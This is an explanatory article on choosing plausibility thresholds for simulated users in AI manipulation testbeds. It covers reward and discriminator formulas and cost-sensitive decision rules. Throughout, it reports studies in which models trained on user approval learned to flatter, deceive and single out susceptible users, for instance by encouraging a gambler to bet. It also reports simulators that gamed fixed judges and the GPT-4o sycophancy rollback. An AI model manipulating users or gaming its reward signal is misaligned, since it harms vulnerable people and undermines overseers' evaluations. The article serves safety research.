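# Setting plausibility thresholds for simulated users when missed vulnerabilities cost more than false alarms

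## Testing for manipulation with simulated users, and two ways to be wrong

A manipulation testbed is a simulated setting in which an AI system talks to simulated users, so that researchers can test whether the system learns to manipulate people or already tends to. Each simulated user is a model, usually a language model prompted or further trained to play the person in the conversation, and it often rates the system's replies too. Some of the manipulation researchers find this way would also work on real people, but some works only because the simulated user behaves as no human would. Researchers need a rule to separate the two, and that rule can err by dismissing manipulation that would work on real people or by accepting manipulation that would not. These errors have different consequences for different people.

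*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), defines manipulation fairly narrowly, as the part of persuasion that bypasses a person's capacity to reason, for instance through false urgency, appeals to guilt or misrepresentation. The study counts the attempt itself as a harm, whether or not the person's beliefs or actions change.

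### Why training on ratings favours influence

Developers train chatbots partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, each reply gets a score, and an update makes the high-scoring kind more likely. If the score is based on a user's approval, a reply can score well because it helped the user or because it changed what the user felt, believed or knew at the moment of rating. The update reinforces the reply in either case.

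The worry is older than today's chatbots. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) cites a remark by the computer scientist Stuart Russell about social media: an algorithm that earns reward from clicks can earn more by making the reader's clicks easier to predict. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the thought an exact form. Call the system's behaviour, seen as a rule from conversation to reply, its policy π. Let ξ stand for the course that a person's wants take over the interaction, and let π₀ be a policy of doing nothing. The policy influences the person if

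P(ξ | π) ≠ P(ξ | π₀),

that is, if the person's wants develop differently with the system than without it. A training objective creates an incentive for influence if this inequality holds for every policy that is optimal under the objective. The definition is neutral about harm, since a good tutor also changes what pupils want. It is also narrower than the problem in one respect, because a system can trick someone into a good rating without changing what that person wants at all.

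The incentive to manipulate people depends on what the system can do. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that a system often gains by trying to change people if it can influence them easily, but gains little if its outputs barely affect them.

Companies do train on such signals. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a Llama model at Meta partly on a prediction of which replies users would give a heart reaction. In live tests, the version that weighted hearts most heavily received 28% more of them. Too much of this training also produced repetitive sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!", which were harmless but which nobody had asked for. The predicted score also tended to be lower for proper refusals, because users seldom reward a refusal.

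### Why researchers simulate the users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) say they used simulated users instead of real ones because of cost and ethics. Their method needs new ratings of the latest version of the model at every round of training, and the conversations cover topics such as drug use and violence. Simulation also lets a researcher repeat a conversation with the same simulated user, changing only one character trait, and compare the model's replies.

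Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 real people and also used simulated conversations. The simulations gave them far more dialogues than they could have collected from participants, and let them prompt the model more adversarially than would have been acceptable with a real person. In the simulated conversations on public policy, 64.5% of the model's replies contained manipulative cues when the prompt called for them, and 22.3% when the prompt only set a covert goal. Akbulut and colleagues describe these results as broadly similar to those from the sessions with people. This suggests that the model writes similar replies to simulated and real users, but it doesn't show whether simulated users give way when real ones would. They also found that the frequency of manipulative cues does not reliably predict whether the manipulation succeeds, and they warn that tests with simulated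 users are only as good as the simulation is realistic.

### One round of the test

The experiment by Williams and colleagues shows the whole loop, and an invented case makes it easier to follow.

The test starts with a user profile. In the part of the experiment that imitates therapy, a language model wrote thousands of profiles, each with a name, age, occupation, problem, history, habits of thought, character traits and an opening message. The profiles covered twelve problems, including gambling. Suppose one describes Martin, a 34-year-old warehouse worker who is behind on his rent and tends to take his chatbot's advice. He writes that he plans to bet this month's wages on five football matches and asks what the chatbot thinks.

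The conversation comes next, and in the therapy setting it is a single reply. Most replies at this stage urge caution because the policy starts out as a safety-trained model. But sampling is random, so a reply is occasionally warmer. Suppose one tells Martin that the plan is bold and that he clearly knows his football.

Next, a second model takes Martin's point of view and rates the reply from 1 to 10. Williams and colleagues used the average rating as the reward, r = Σ k·p(k), where p(k) is the probability the model gave to rating k, rather than taking a single rating from the model. If simulated Martin gives the praise a 9 with probability 0.6 and an 8 with probability 0.4, the reward is 8.6.

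The training update uses only the best-rated sixteenth and the worst-rated sixteenth of the conversations. Out of 160, the policy learns to imitate ten and avoid ten. If the praise scored 8.6 and the sober replies scored 4, the praise is likely to be among the ten it learns to imitate. The new policy then talks to new users, and the cycle repeats.

The last step is to inspect the trained policy's replies. Williams and colleagues had another language model grade them for harm and also examined examples themselves. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme as training went on. In the therapy setting, the policy learned to encourage drinking, theft and gambling in users who rewarded encouragement.

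The simulated user in this set-up rates every reply, which real users don't do. On Meta's chatbot, Han and colleagues report, about 0.1% of messages get a heart. The researchers used the best and worst sixteenths because the models were very bad at giving sparse feedback when prompted to.

### Would a real person reward the praise?

Everything the test shows about Martin depends on that 8.6. There is some evidence that real people would side with him. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports that 500 participants talked briefly to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the flattering one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who did tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

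*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) reports more mixed results. The study assigned each of about 400 people one of four versions of a chatbot, either to discuss policy or to get help with an email. People rated the version told to put accuracy first as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but they rated the openly flattering versions no higher than the same model without special instructions. Real users therefore seem to rate candour lower than a chatbot's default behaviour, but not to rate added flattery higher. A simulator that gives lavish praise a nine may be overstating how much users like it, although these participants had nothing as serious as their rent at stake.

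Some people in Martin's position would therefore thank the chatbot and many would not, which is enough for the finding to count. An exploit is a behaviour of the policy that uses harmful means to win a good rating or another response that the training rewards. A real exploit is one that would also work on some real people, however few. The definition sets no minimum share of people because training does not need one to produce an exploit. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, the policy learned to single out susceptible users when they made up only 2% of the population. A susceptible user is a person, real or simulated, on whom a given manipulation works far more often than on most people. Williams and colleagues call their simulated susceptible users "gameable".

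In a different profile, Martin has not placed a bet for eight months and asks for help getting through Saturday without one. The chatbot praises his instinct for a winner and suggests a stake, and the simulated Martin thanks it and rates it a nine. It is hard to imagine a real person doing that. A response that no real person would give in the situation is a simulator artifact, and researchers can learn about the simulator, but not about people, from an exploit that depends on it.

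Artifacts are common enough to matter. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that the model is more sycophantic than the user in conversations with humans, but simulated users are more sycophantic than the model, starting with their first responding turn. That bias bears directly on Martin's nine. Excess politeness is another artifact. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), telling simulated users to use "please" and "thank you" sparingly moved 11 of 18 test tasks into a different difficulty class.

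### Keeping and discarding

A plausibility filter discards exploits that depend on user responses judged unlike those of real people. It typically scores how human the user's side of each case looks compared with a reference population, the set of real people or conversations used as the standard. The filter discards any case that scores below the plausibility threshold. Because no score perfectly separates real responses from artificial ones, any threshold can cause the filter to discard realistic exploits or keep unrealistic ones.

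| | The exploit would work on some real people | The exploit depends on a simulator artifact |
|---|---|---|
| **Filter keeps the case** | Correct finding | False alarm |
| **Filter discards the case** | Missed vulnerability | Correct discard |

A false alarm first affects the researchers, who spend time on a problem that does not exist. If they publish it and someone shows that no human would behave that way, people will take their next warning less seriously. Artifacts can also obscure good evidence. In *What Would GPT Click* (2026), a study of simulated participants in design research, the model's responses included complaints about imaginary loading speeds and praise for icons that were not there, which made it harder to see the responses that human data did support. False alarms may affect users too. If a developer reacts to one by making the chatbot refuse all talk of betting, an adult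 who wants to know how odds work gets a refusal for no good reason.

A missed vulnerability does the researchers almost no harm, at least at first. It harms users, who never learn that a test existed or that somebody set the relevant case aside. Developers can't count on complaints to reveal the mistake either. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude, describes users who adopted distorted beliefs that the chatbot had validated, and who often acted on them. Most showed continued belief rather than regret. Users who sent messages that the chatbot had drafted for them often did regret it, sometimes immediately, so some harms do surface by themselves.

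False alarms are also easier to correct than missed vulnerabilities, because a case that the filter keeps will usually be checked again, perhaps in a study with people, while a discarded case will not. If the filter removes conversations from the training data before the update, the policy may not learn the exploit during the test at all. The inspection would then find no problem, even though the policy could still learn the exploit from real users after release.

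Something similar happened at OpenAI in April 2025, though without simulated users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the small group of users in the live trial liked it, and OpenAI launched it. The model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. OpenAI could act quickly because the change was visible across the whole user base. An exploit that works on one user in a thousand would be much harder for a developer to notice. The threshold should be set according to how much worse a missed vulnerability is than a false alarm.

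### Two filters with similar names

Researchers also use harm filters, which check whether the assistant's reply is harmful. These are easy to confuse with plausibility filters, which check whether the user's response is humanlike. In Martin's first conversation, a harm filter should flag the praise, whoever Martin is, while a plausibility filter should assess only his nine.

The "veto" models of Williams and colleagues are harm filters. A language model read each conversation chosen as a good example for training and removed it if it judged the assistant's behaviour problematic. One variant scored harm from 1 to 5 and removed everything above a threshold of 2. Because the vetoes measured harm rather than how believable the user was, their mixed results are not evidence for or against filtering by plausibility.

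There are also judges for the user's side. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, have a language model score how hard it is to tell a simulated response from the real user's, given that user's history. They train the simulator on this score, but the same kind of score could be used in a plausibility filter. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) contains a scheme for grading the realism of a whole test scenario, including whether the simulated side makes requests that a real user plausibly would. Under this scheme, an unrealistic scenario does not necessarily invalidate worrying behaviour by the system under test, a caution that applies to every plausibility filter.

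After Carroll presented the same experiments in a talk, *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a listener raised a third possibility by asking whether one could train a model to recognise gameable users and keep them out of training. Such a filter would remove people for being susceptible, even though they may be real. That would defeat the purpose of a test meant to find out what happens to susceptible people. A plausibility filter does the same thing by accident if it treats unusual compliance as a sign that the user is fake.

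The word "conservative" adds to the confusion. A researcher who fears overclaiming would call a filter conservative if it lets little through, while someone who fears for the users would call it conservative if it discards little. Williams and colleagues use "conservative estimate" in the ordinary scientific sense, for a figure that probably understates the problem, and a filter that is conservative in that sense misses the most vulnerabilities. "Strict" and "lenient" avoid the ambiguity. A strict filter has a high threshold and keeps only cases that look clearly human, so it tends to miss vulnerabilities. A lenient filter discards only cases that look clearly non-human, so it produces more false alarms.

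## How the plausibility of a simulated user is measured

A plausibility filter needs a score for each case. Researchers score simulated users by comparing their overall behaviour with that of real users, by training a model to tell the two apart, by checking a simulated user against the particular person it imitates, or by asking people to judge. Most of this work is on simulators meant to predict how well a chatbot, coding agent or shopping assistant will serve its users. The scores are only partly suited to manipulation testbeds, because some real person might still give a response that is very unusual in the reference population.

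### Comparing whole populations

In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) compared how often each kind of behaviour occurs among real and simulated users. They took sets of 5,000 conversations about coding and about writing from WildChat, a collection of one million conversations between people and chatbots. Each conversation had a summary of what the user wanted. A simulator used the summary to play the user in a new conversation with a fixed assistant, so every real conversation had a simulated counterpart with the same goal.

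A language model then described the user's behaviour in each conversation on six facets: the requests, the responses to the assistant, the background information the user gave, the style of communication, and two sets of dialogue acts, which are labels for conversational moves such as informing or affirming. Another model converted each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. A clustering algorithm (k-means) then sorted the real and simulated conversations together into 500 groups of similar behaviour. The written descriptions were necessary because, when Mehri and colleagues embedded the raw conversations instead, simulated users looked deceptively close to real ones, since both used similar words about the same subjects.

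Let P(c) be the share of real conversations that fall in cluster c, and Q(c) the share of simulated ones. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the gap in two directions:

Forward: KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(c) · log [P(c) / Q(c)]

Backward: KL(Q ‖ P) = Σ Q(c) · log [Q(c) / P(c)]

Both divergences are zero if the two distributions match. The forward divergence grows when real users often do something that simulated users rarely or never do, which is low recall. The backward divergence grows when simulated users often do something that real users rarely do, which is low precision. A small correction to the shares keeps the formulas finite when a cluster contains no real or no simulated conversations.

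Suppose 10% of real users answer an unhelpful reply with one curt line, but only 1% of simulated users do. That cluster adds 0.10 × ln 10, or about 0.23, to the forward divergence. If 10% of simulated users but only 1% of real ones end with effusive thanks, that cluster adds about 0.23 to the backward divergence. Rare behaviour adds much less. A cluster with 1% of real users and 0.1% of simulated ones adds only about 0.023 to the forward divergence, although the simulator underrepresents it by the same factor of ten.

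Mehri and colleagues matched each real conversation with one in which a different real user had a similar goal, to find out how large a gap to expect by chance. They then tested 24 simulators, four of which are in the table.

| | Coding, forward | Coding, backward | Writing, forward | Writing, backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Real users against other real users** | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.016 | 0.017 |
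| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 0.260 | 0.256 | 0.482 | 0.471 |
| **GPT-5.4** | 0.261 | 0.265 | 0.482 | 0.489 |
| **UserLM-8b** | 0.328 | 0.388 | 0.392 | 0.424 |
| **Qwen3.5-2B** | 0.584 | 0.591 | 0.630 | 0.642 |

On coding tasks, the best simulators diverged from real users about ten times as much as two groups of real users diverged from each other. The gap was wider on writing tasks. UserLM-8b, a model trained to write the user's side of conversations, came closest to real users on writing tasks, but its training data overlap with the test conversations. A simple linear classifier could tell real from simulated users by their embeddings with 91% to nearly 100% accuracy, depending on the simulator.

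The clusters also show where a simulator goes wrong. On coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro produced too few terse, businesslike users who give orders, and too many who were enthusiastic, grateful and careful to say goodbye. This surplus of friendly, cooperative users is a known problem in simulated populations. Switching to another model often changes little, since many simulators behave alike. Choosing at random between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 for each conversation helped slightly, reducing the forward divergence on coding from 0.260 to 0.236.

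### What a filter can repair

Filtering can improve precision. Suppose a plausibility filter keeps a share a(c) of the simulated conversations in cluster c. After filtering, that cluster makes up

Q′(c) = a(c) · Q(c) / Σ a(j) · Q(j)

of the simulated population, where the sum runs over all clusters j. If the filter discards most of the effusive thanks, everything else takes up a larger share and the population looks more like the real one. But where Q(c) is zero, Q′(c) is zero too, whatever the filter does. If the simulator never plays a gambler who hides his debts from the chatbot, the policy can't learn to exploit him, and a lower threshold won't bring him back.

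A strict filter can lower recall by setting a(c) close to zero for behaviour that is real but rare. The threshold therefore controls how many real exploits the filter discards, but not how many never arise because the simulator lacks the users on whom they would work. A testbed may have excellent precision and still include very few of the users it is meant to represent.

KL divergence describes a population of conversations and doesn't measure whether a single one is plausible. But Mehri and colleagues sort clusters by their ratio of real to simulated conversations, and a filter could discard cases from the clusters that are mostly simulated. A discriminator makes a similar comparison for each individual conversation.

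### Training a model to spot the simulation

A discriminator is a model that estimates the probability that a conversation comes from a real user. If it learns from equal numbers of real and simulated conversations, Bayes' rule gives the score that a perfect discriminator would assign to a conversation x:

D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)),

where p(x) is how often real users produce x and q(x) is how often simulated users do. The score depends on the simulator as well as on people. Take a response that one real user in 1,000 gives, and one simulated user in ten. Its score is 0.001 / 0.101, or about 0.01. A simulator artifact scores 0, since p(x) is 0. A threshold of 0.5 discards both, and an imperfect discriminator will hardly be able to tell 0.01 from 0.

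This is a problem for manipulation testbeds, which may include a far higher share of susceptible users than the general population. Susceptible users' responses would score low simply because they are overrepresented, unless researchers correct for this, for instance by reweighting the discriminator's training conversations.

*Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) uses a discriminator to train a simulator called UserLM-2.0. The discriminator is a small language model that reads a summary of the user's goal and everything the user wrote in a conversation. Gul and colleagues left out the assistant's replies because differences in style between assistants always revealed which conversations were simulated.

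That choice makes sense for their purpose, but it would seriously weaken a plausibility filter for manipulation. The Martin who wants to get through Saturday without a bet, for example, thanks the chatbot for suggesting one. "Thanks, that really helps" is something a person might write, and it is implausible only as a reply to that suggestion. A discriminator given only the user's messages cannot detect the mismatch.

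### When simulators learn to beat the score

Gul and colleagues rewarded the simulator whenever the discriminator rated a conversation more likely real than not. When the discriminator stayed fixed, the simulator learned to earn the highest reward within 75 training steps by writing much longer messages over fewer turns. This raised the discriminator's ratings without making the simulated users more natural, so the researchers retrained the discriminator every 25 steps on the simulator's latest conversations.

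Each version was scored by the share of its conversations that fooled at least one of three separate discriminators. The version with the retrained discriminator scored 71.8%, compared with 42.0% for the version with no naturalness reward and 11.3% for the version with the fixed discriminator. Two versions rewarded according to a prompted language model's opinion also did worse than the one with no naturalness reward, at 14.0% and 24.5%. Optimising for a poor measure of plausibility made the simulated users less plausible than using no naturalness reward.

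The successful version still did poorly against one of the three test discriminators, a specialist that Gul and colleagues trained separately for each simulator. On average, this discriminator gave conversations from UserLM-2.0 a 9.4% probability of being real, down from 25.3% before reinforcement learning. Real conversations got 96.4%. The training had made the simulator better at its task and at evading some detectors, but easier for a detector trained specifically for it to recognise. About a fifth of real conversations also failed when Gul and colleagues added their checks for quality and for whether the user had conveyed the whole task.

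Wang and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with their Turing reward. The language model that acts as judge gives a score s from 1 to 7, which is higher the more it takes the simulated reply for the human one. The reward is

r = (min(s, 5) − 1) / 6,

so the simulator gains nothing by going above 5. In early experiments, the simulator had learned to write replies that the judge rated as much more human than those of actual humans, which the researchers took as a sign that it was exploiting the judge. The cap reduces the incentive, but they warn that a simulator may still learn to exploit whatever systematic blind spots the judge has.

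A manipulation testbed could create this pressure even without training the simulator. A policy that learns only from conversations that pass a plausibility filter could learn to favour replies that draw convincing responses from the simulated user, including simulator artifacts that the filter misses. A score that works well on a fixed set of conversations may become less reliable once it is used to filter a policy's training data.

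### Checking a simulated user against a particular person

Some scores measure how closely a simulated user behaves like the specific person it imitates. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested scores of this kind and several others by deliberately adding defects to simulations. They started from real sessions in which a person and an AI agent made something together. A language model extracted a profile of the user's goal, requirements, style and conditions for stopping from each session. A simulator with this profile then worked with a new agent, once normally and once with a defect. A good score should be lower for the defective replay.

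Five of the ten defects gave the simulated user a different goal, removed the requirements, changed the writing style, switched the language, or turned the user into a co-programmer who fixes the agent's bugs. Three made the user stop early, state every requirement at the start, or approve broken work. The other two made the user favour one agent, or turned dissatisfaction with the original agent into a permanent trait.

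Zhou and colleagues counted a defect as detected if at least one score in an evaluation method reliably dropped. Three earlier methods, SimulatorArena, VISTA and SWE-Together, detected six, five and six of the ten defects, respectively. Of the ten, users who approved broken work most resemble a simulator artifact in a manipulation testbed, since they are satisfied whatever the assistant does. The earlier methods' combined scores rated populations of such users above the unmodified ones. Scores that reward polite and coherent messages could explain this, but a filter built on them would keep the users it should discard.

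The method that Zhou and colleagues propose detected all ten defects. It combines comparisons between populations with three scores for individual users, which cover goals, requirements and persona. The persona score is the average of two parts. One is how closely the simulated user's writing style matches the real user's. The other is how often the simulated user applies the real user's standards when judging the agent's work:

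C = N(enacted) / (N(enacted) + N(violated)),

where the counts are of the standards that the simulated user followed and broke. If the real user insisted on an image of a certain size and the simulated user accepts a smaller one, that standard counts as violated. Standards that never came up do not count.

One population measure, which compares how often users do things like report bugs, ask for changes or tell the agent to go on, perfectly separated unmodified populations from populations in which every user approved broken work. But when half of the users or fewer had this defect, none of the population measures that Zhou and colleagues propose did better than chance. A comparison of averages can therefore miss an artifact that affects a minority of simulated users, and the artifacts that matter in a testbed may well affect only a minority.

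### How many real users does a filter discard?

Zhou and colleagues also used the scores as filters. They pooled the five defects that concern individual users: changed goals, missing requirements, swapped style, switched language and unwanted programming help. Then they set each threshold so that 5% or 10% of the defective replays passed, and counted how many real sessions and how many unmodified simulations also passed.

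| | Real sessions kept, 5% of defective replays pass | Real sessions kept, 10% pass | Unmodified simulations kept, 5% pass | Unmodified simulations kept, 10% pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Persona score** | 68% | 77% | 10% | 17% |
| **Best earlier metric** | 28% | 55% | 5–6% | 11% |

With the stricter threshold, the better score still discards 32% of real people's sessions, and the best earlier metric discards 72%. The choice of score and the threshold therefore both matter a good deal, since any calculation of a strict filter's drawbacks must include these losses.

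The persona score has an AUROC of 0.90 for telling real sessions from defective replays, but only 0.62 for telling unmodified simulations from defective ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen good case scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Much of the score's success with real sessions may come from detecting that a session is simulated, whatever its defects. Real sessions probably also have an advantage because each user's standard comes from that user's own session.

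The real sessions roughly indicate how much genuine human behaviour a plausibility threshold would reject. But a manipulation testbed contains only simulated users, and the plausibility filter has to sort the believable ones from the rest. The figure of 0.62 more closely reflects performance on that task, and it is barely better than guessing.

There are two further reasons not to transfer these numbers directly. The filtering test left out the users who approve broken work. On those, the persona score was lower for the defective replay than for its unmodified counterpart in 63% of pairs, with ties counted as half, so it detects them only weakly. More importantly, the real users were doing ordinary computer work, such as making apps, games, design assets and documents. Nobody knows what share of conversations the same thresholds would keep if the users were people in distress asking a chatbot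 whether to drink or gamble.

### Being consistent is not the same as being human

Consistency with a particular person is also a stricter requirement than plausibility. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, a real user who wants to start a YouTube channel chooses alternate history as its subject. The simulated user, given different suggestions by a different agent, chooses internet mysteries. The score for goals records a major departure, which is correct if the aim is to reproduce that user. But a real person could easily have chosen internet mysteries, so a filter that discards the simulated response loses a realistic one.

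The opposite error is also possible, because real people are not very consistent. Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable User Simulation*, had a language model judge how well users matched cognitive profiles extracted from their own conversations. Real users scored 0.72, and simulators prompted with the profiles scored 0.90. The scores from a second judge model were lower but showed a similar gap, at 0.58 for real users and 0.86 for the simulators. The prompted simulators were also less varied than people, because they followed the profiles so closely that they became stereotypes of the people described.

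A high persona score is therefore weak evidence of plausibility in a testbed. If Martin's profile describes him as tending to take his chatbot's advice, a simulator may have him take it every time, even when the real Martin would have become suspicious. This would raise the persona score. To guard against this, a filter could treat scores well above the human range as suspect, much as the cap on the Turing reward does for judgements of style.

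### Human judgement

Human judgment seems a natural measure of plausibility. Wang and colleagues showed 360 participants a user's earlier messages, followed by one real and one simulated reply, and asked which reply the user had written. For chatbot conversations, participants chose the reply from the simulator trained with the Turing reward 57% of the time.

In most conditions, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the real reply at least as often as the majority of about six participants did. This supports using a model to judge large numbers of cases, but it seems to conflict with Gul and colleagues' finding that language-model judges worked badly as a training reward. Both results could hold if a judge is accurate on the replies simulators ordinarily write but has weaknesses that a simulator learns to exploit during training.

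People seem to be more reliable when comparing behaviour. Mehri and colleagues showed 15 annotators three descriptions of user behaviour, two from one cluster and one from another, and asked which was the odd one out. The annotators were right 86.7% of the time, compared with 33% expected from guessing. This confirms that the clusters group similar behaviour, although the test used only 25 sets of descriptions.

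A plausibility filter has to decide whether any real person would respond in a given way to a given manipulative reply, and neither study tested this. The participants in the Turing test judged whether a message sounded like a particular person, and someone can recognise Martin's style without knowing whether he would place the bet.

### Logs contain answers to other assistants

All these methods take their standard of human behaviour mainly from recorded conversations, which show how people respond to a kind of message only if some assistant sent it. Most assistants in these conversations were trying to help, so the recordings contain few reactions to an assistant that flatters a gambler into betting, and even fewer to one that learned to do so over many rounds of training.

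A filter may discard such a reaction because nothing in the reference population resembles it. If the filter checks only the user's messages, it may instead accept the reaction because it looks like any other message of thanks. The missing data can therefore cause both missed vulnerabilities and false alarms, and collecting more conversations with helpful assistants won't solve the problem.

Preparing the data can narrow the reference population further. Gul and colleagues used only the non-toxic part of WildChat and filtered out conversations with a single user message, among others, which left about 199,000 of 3.2 million conversations. Mehri and colleagues used only English conversations. These choices are reasonable for a general simulator, but they may remove some of the angry, confused or distressed users that a manipulation testbed needs.

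Tennenholtz and colleagues show how a simulator trained on logs can fail when it is used with a different assistant. Developers often have a model read each complete conversation and label the user, then train the simulator to act according to the label. If the label is "easily frustrated" but the assistant in the logs caused the frustration with bad answers, the simulated user will be angry even with an assistant that does everything right. The researchers call this look-ahead bias because the label contains information about what the assistant in the logs would do later in the conversation.

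Their worked example has an assistant that recommends one of two items. Customers buy the first 20% of the time and the second 80% of the time. The assistant in the logs recommended each item equally often, so half of its customers bought something:

0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5.

A simulator that labels users as buyers and non-buyers at this rate will still produce purchases 50% of the time when a new assistant always recommends the second item, although the true rate is now 80%. If the purchase were a bet, the simulator would understate the harm done by a policy that has learned to encourage every gambler.

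The error can also build up over a conversation. Tennenholtz and colleagues consider the ratio between the true probability of the user's replies and their probability under the simulator. If the mismatch at each turn has a variance of at least η, the variance of the ratio after T turns is at least (1 + η)^T − 1. With η = 0.1, this lower bound is 0.1 after one turn and about 5.7 after twenty. A simulator that seems adequate in single replies can therefore be useless for studying a long relationship between a user and a chatbot.

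One study trained simulators on conversations with nine styles of shopping assistant and tested them on four others. With a very terse assistant, real users wrote 11.7 words per turn and showed negative sentiment in 11.9% of cases. The standard simulator wrote 25.4 words and showed negative sentiment in 26.8%. A version that updated the user's state at each turn and had access to the assistant's instructions came much closer, with 11.8 words and 12.2%. This is encouraging, but a chatty and a terse shopping assistant differ much less than a helpful chatbot and a manipulative one.

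Fixing a simulated user's traits before the conversation avoids look-ahead bias, because the outcome can't leak into the profile. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, a language model wrote the therapy profiles in advance. Such profiles don't specify how a person with those traits would respond to manipulation, so the simulator has to fill the gap from its training data.

Researchers can fill part of the gap by recording how people respond to deliberately bad assistants. *ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) paired real users with both good and deliberately bad clothing recommenders and collected the users' own satisfaction ratings. This made it possible to test whether simulators react realistically to unfamiliar behaviour. All the simulators fell short of real users, though those that had learned from data adapted better than one that relied on a prompt.

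A bad recommender is still a poor substitute for a manipulative chatbot, because it tends to annoy people, whereas a successful manipulator may please them. Akbulut and colleagues ran sessions between real participants and a model prompted to manipulate, and these sessions are closer to the reference a plausibility filter would need.

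## Setting the threshold from the costs of the two errors

When two actions, such as keeping or discarding a case, can lead to errors that differ in cost, the usual rule is to choose the action with the lower expected cost, meaning the average cost over many such cases. Elkan (2001) develops this rule for machine learning in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. In a manipulation testbed, where a missed vulnerability costs more than a false alarm, the rule often favours keeping exploits that are probably artifacts.

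### Deriving the cut-off

Let p be the probability that an exploit is real, given everything the filter knows about the case. Let C_miss be the cost of a missed vulnerability and C_alarm the cost of a false alarm, and suppose for now that correct decisions cost nothing. Discarding the case has an expected cost of p · C_miss, and keeping it has an expected cost of (1 − p) · C_alarm. Keeping is cheaper when

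(1 − p) · C_alarm < p · C_miss,

which rearranges to

p > C_alarm / (C_alarm + C_miss).

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the filter should keep any exploit with at least a one-half probability of being real. If a miss is twenty times as bad, the threshold falls to 1/21, or about 5%, and the filter should keep an exploit even if there is a 95% chance that it is an artifact of the simulator. Elkan gives the example of a bank, which can reasonably refuse a large credit card transaction even when it is most likely legitimate.

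Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so researchers can measure them in hours, money or harm. They have to measure every outcome from the same baseline, though. Elkan criticises a well-known set of German credit data for breaking this rule. The data's cost table assigns the bank a cost for turning away a good customer but none for turning away a bad one, although the bank's cash position is the same in both cases. Researchers would make a similar mistake in a testbed if they counted harm to users as a cost of a miss and also counted avoiding that harm as a benefit of a correct finding. This double counting would roughly halve the cut-off.

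Correctly keeping a real exploit also has a cost, because someone has to review it. If that review costs r, the cut-off becomes C_alarm / (C_alarm + C_miss − r). With a miss at 20, a false alarm at 1 and a review at 0.5, the cut-off rises only from 4.8% to 4.9%. The review cost can be ignored unless it comes close to the cost of a miss.

### From a score to a probability

The formula needs a probability, which a plausibility score usually isn't. Zhou and colleagues, for example, describe the scores in their evaluation suite as an index and warn against reading them as calibrated probabilities. To convert a score s into p, researchers need to know how much more often real exploits get that score than artifacts do, which is the likelihood ratio

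L(s) = P(s | real) / P(s | artifact).

They also need the base rate b, the share of real exploits among all the cases that reach the filter. Bayes' rule then gives

p / (1 − p) = L(s) · b / (1 − b),

and the filter should keep a case when

L(s) > (C_alarm / C_miss) · (1 − b) / b.

Engineers know this rule from signal detection, the theory of telling a signal from noise. *Theory of signal detectability*, a later paper on receiver design, credits Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954) with the classical result that the best detector computes the likelihood ratio.

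Testbeds that weigh the two errors the same way can need very different thresholds if their base rates of real exploits differ. If a miss is twenty times as bad as a false alarm and the base rate is 10%, the filter should keep any case with a likelihood ratio above 0.45. That includes cases whose scores are twice as common among artifacts as among real exploits. If the base rate is 1%, the ratio has to exceed 4.95.

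A score that ranks cases correctly is still useful even if its scale is wrong. Elkan gives the example of naive Bayes classifiers, which tend to produce probabilities too close to 0 or 1 but usually put cases in the right order. Researchers can find by experiment which score to use in place of the theoretical cut-off. For a plausibility filter, they need a set of exploits that they already know, from other evidence, to be real or artificial.

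### A thousand exploits

Suppose a trained policy has produced 1,000 exploits, of which 100 are real and 900 are artifacts. Suppose also that a plausibility filter works as well on them as Zhou and colleagues' persona score did on real people's sessions. A strict threshold that passes 5% of artifacts would then keep 68 real exploits and 45 artifacts, while a more lenient one that passes 10% would keep 77 real exploits and 90 artifacts.

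The lenient setting therefore catches 9 more real exploits but raises 45 more false alarms. It is the better choice if one miss is worse than five false alarms. The cut-off formula gives the same answer, because 9 of the 54 extra cases are real, or one in six, which equals 1/(1 + 5).

The table adds up the cost of both errors, with one false alarm as the unit.

| | Real exploits kept | False alarms | Total cost if a miss costs 5 | If a miss costs 20 | If a miss costs 50 |
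|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Discard everything** | 0 | 0 | 500 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| **Stricter setting** | 68 | 45 | 205 | 685 | 1,645 |
| **More lenient setting** | 77 | 90 | 205 | 550 | 1,240 |
| **Keep everything** | 100 | 900 | 900 | 900 | 900 |

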